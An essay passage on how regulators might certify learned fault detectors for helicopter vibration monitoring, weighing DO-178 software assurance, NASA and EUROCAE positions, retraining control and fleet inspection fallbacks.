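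The test evidence should include data from outside the training and test sets, as NASA recommends. If the team used simulated faults, the file should list the simulator's assumptions.

Change control is difficult for detectors that retrain often. ATHMoS, for example, updates its models too often for each update to go through a full approval. A regulator could approve a frozen model, or it could approve the retraining procedure, with automatic tests and limits on how much the results may change. Approving the procedure is riskier because each retraining could teach the model to treat a little more of a slowly developing fault as normal and still pass the tests.

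The fallback also has to work for a whole fleet. Suppose an operator has extended its inspection interval from 50 to 200 hours, and its helicopters are spread evenly through that interval. If the detector fails and the 50-hour limit applies again immediately, three-quarters of the fleet is overdue. The operator needs enough technicians for those inspections, or an approved catch-up period that doesn't leave risky bearings in service.

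### Can learned models meet software assurance standards?

Conventional software assurance starts with written requirements. Under DO-178, the main standard for airborne software, engineers trace the code to those requirements and measure how much of the code their tests run. Learned models fit this method poorly because much of their behaviour comes from training data.

There is good reason to doubt that the existing method of approving software can be extended to neural networks. A single input can exercise nearly all of a network's code, so complete code coverage reveals little about how the network will respond to other inputs. Engineers also can't trace an individual weight to a requirement such as "detect a cracked gear". The ECSS handbook acknowledges that existing European software rules suit deterministic control algorithms but not learning systems. NASA's handbook states that "No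 provable means yet exists to certify AI/ML for safety-critical roles".

Rare failures strengthen the sceptics' case. Even if engineers prove that the installed network performs exactly the same calculations as the one they trained, they still don't know whether it will flag a type of crack that isn't in any recording.

Supporters of certification can reply that conventional assurance doesn't show whether a fixed rule will warn of a failure in time either. On the S-92A, engineers could have proved that the software calculated the bearing's vibration ratio correctly, but Sikorsky still had to learn from data whether the limit was right and whether the bearing would produce a warning in time.

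A learned detector can also be more predictable than EUROCAE's working group suggests when it describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". A neural network with fixed weights normally gives the same score for the same data. Engineers can specify its permitted inputs, required hit rate and maximum false-alarm rate, then add conventional checks.

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer also point to tasks that conventional engineering can't readily handle, such as seeing in poor visibility. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which could benefit from a workable approval route. Their argument is weaker for telemetry review, where inspections and fixed rules already provide some protection.

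A NASA handbook topic says there is no proven way to certify AI, but it allows AI in safety-critical code if the project develops and vets a plan for the AI's development, training and testing. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

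The sceptics have the stronger argument when a learned detector controls an engine shutdown or is the only protection against a new kind of failure. Their argument is weaker when a frozen detector monitors one slow, well-understood form of wear, because the operator can keep the old inspections while collecting evidence. If the detector misses too many defects, the operator can keep it as an advisory tool or stop using it.
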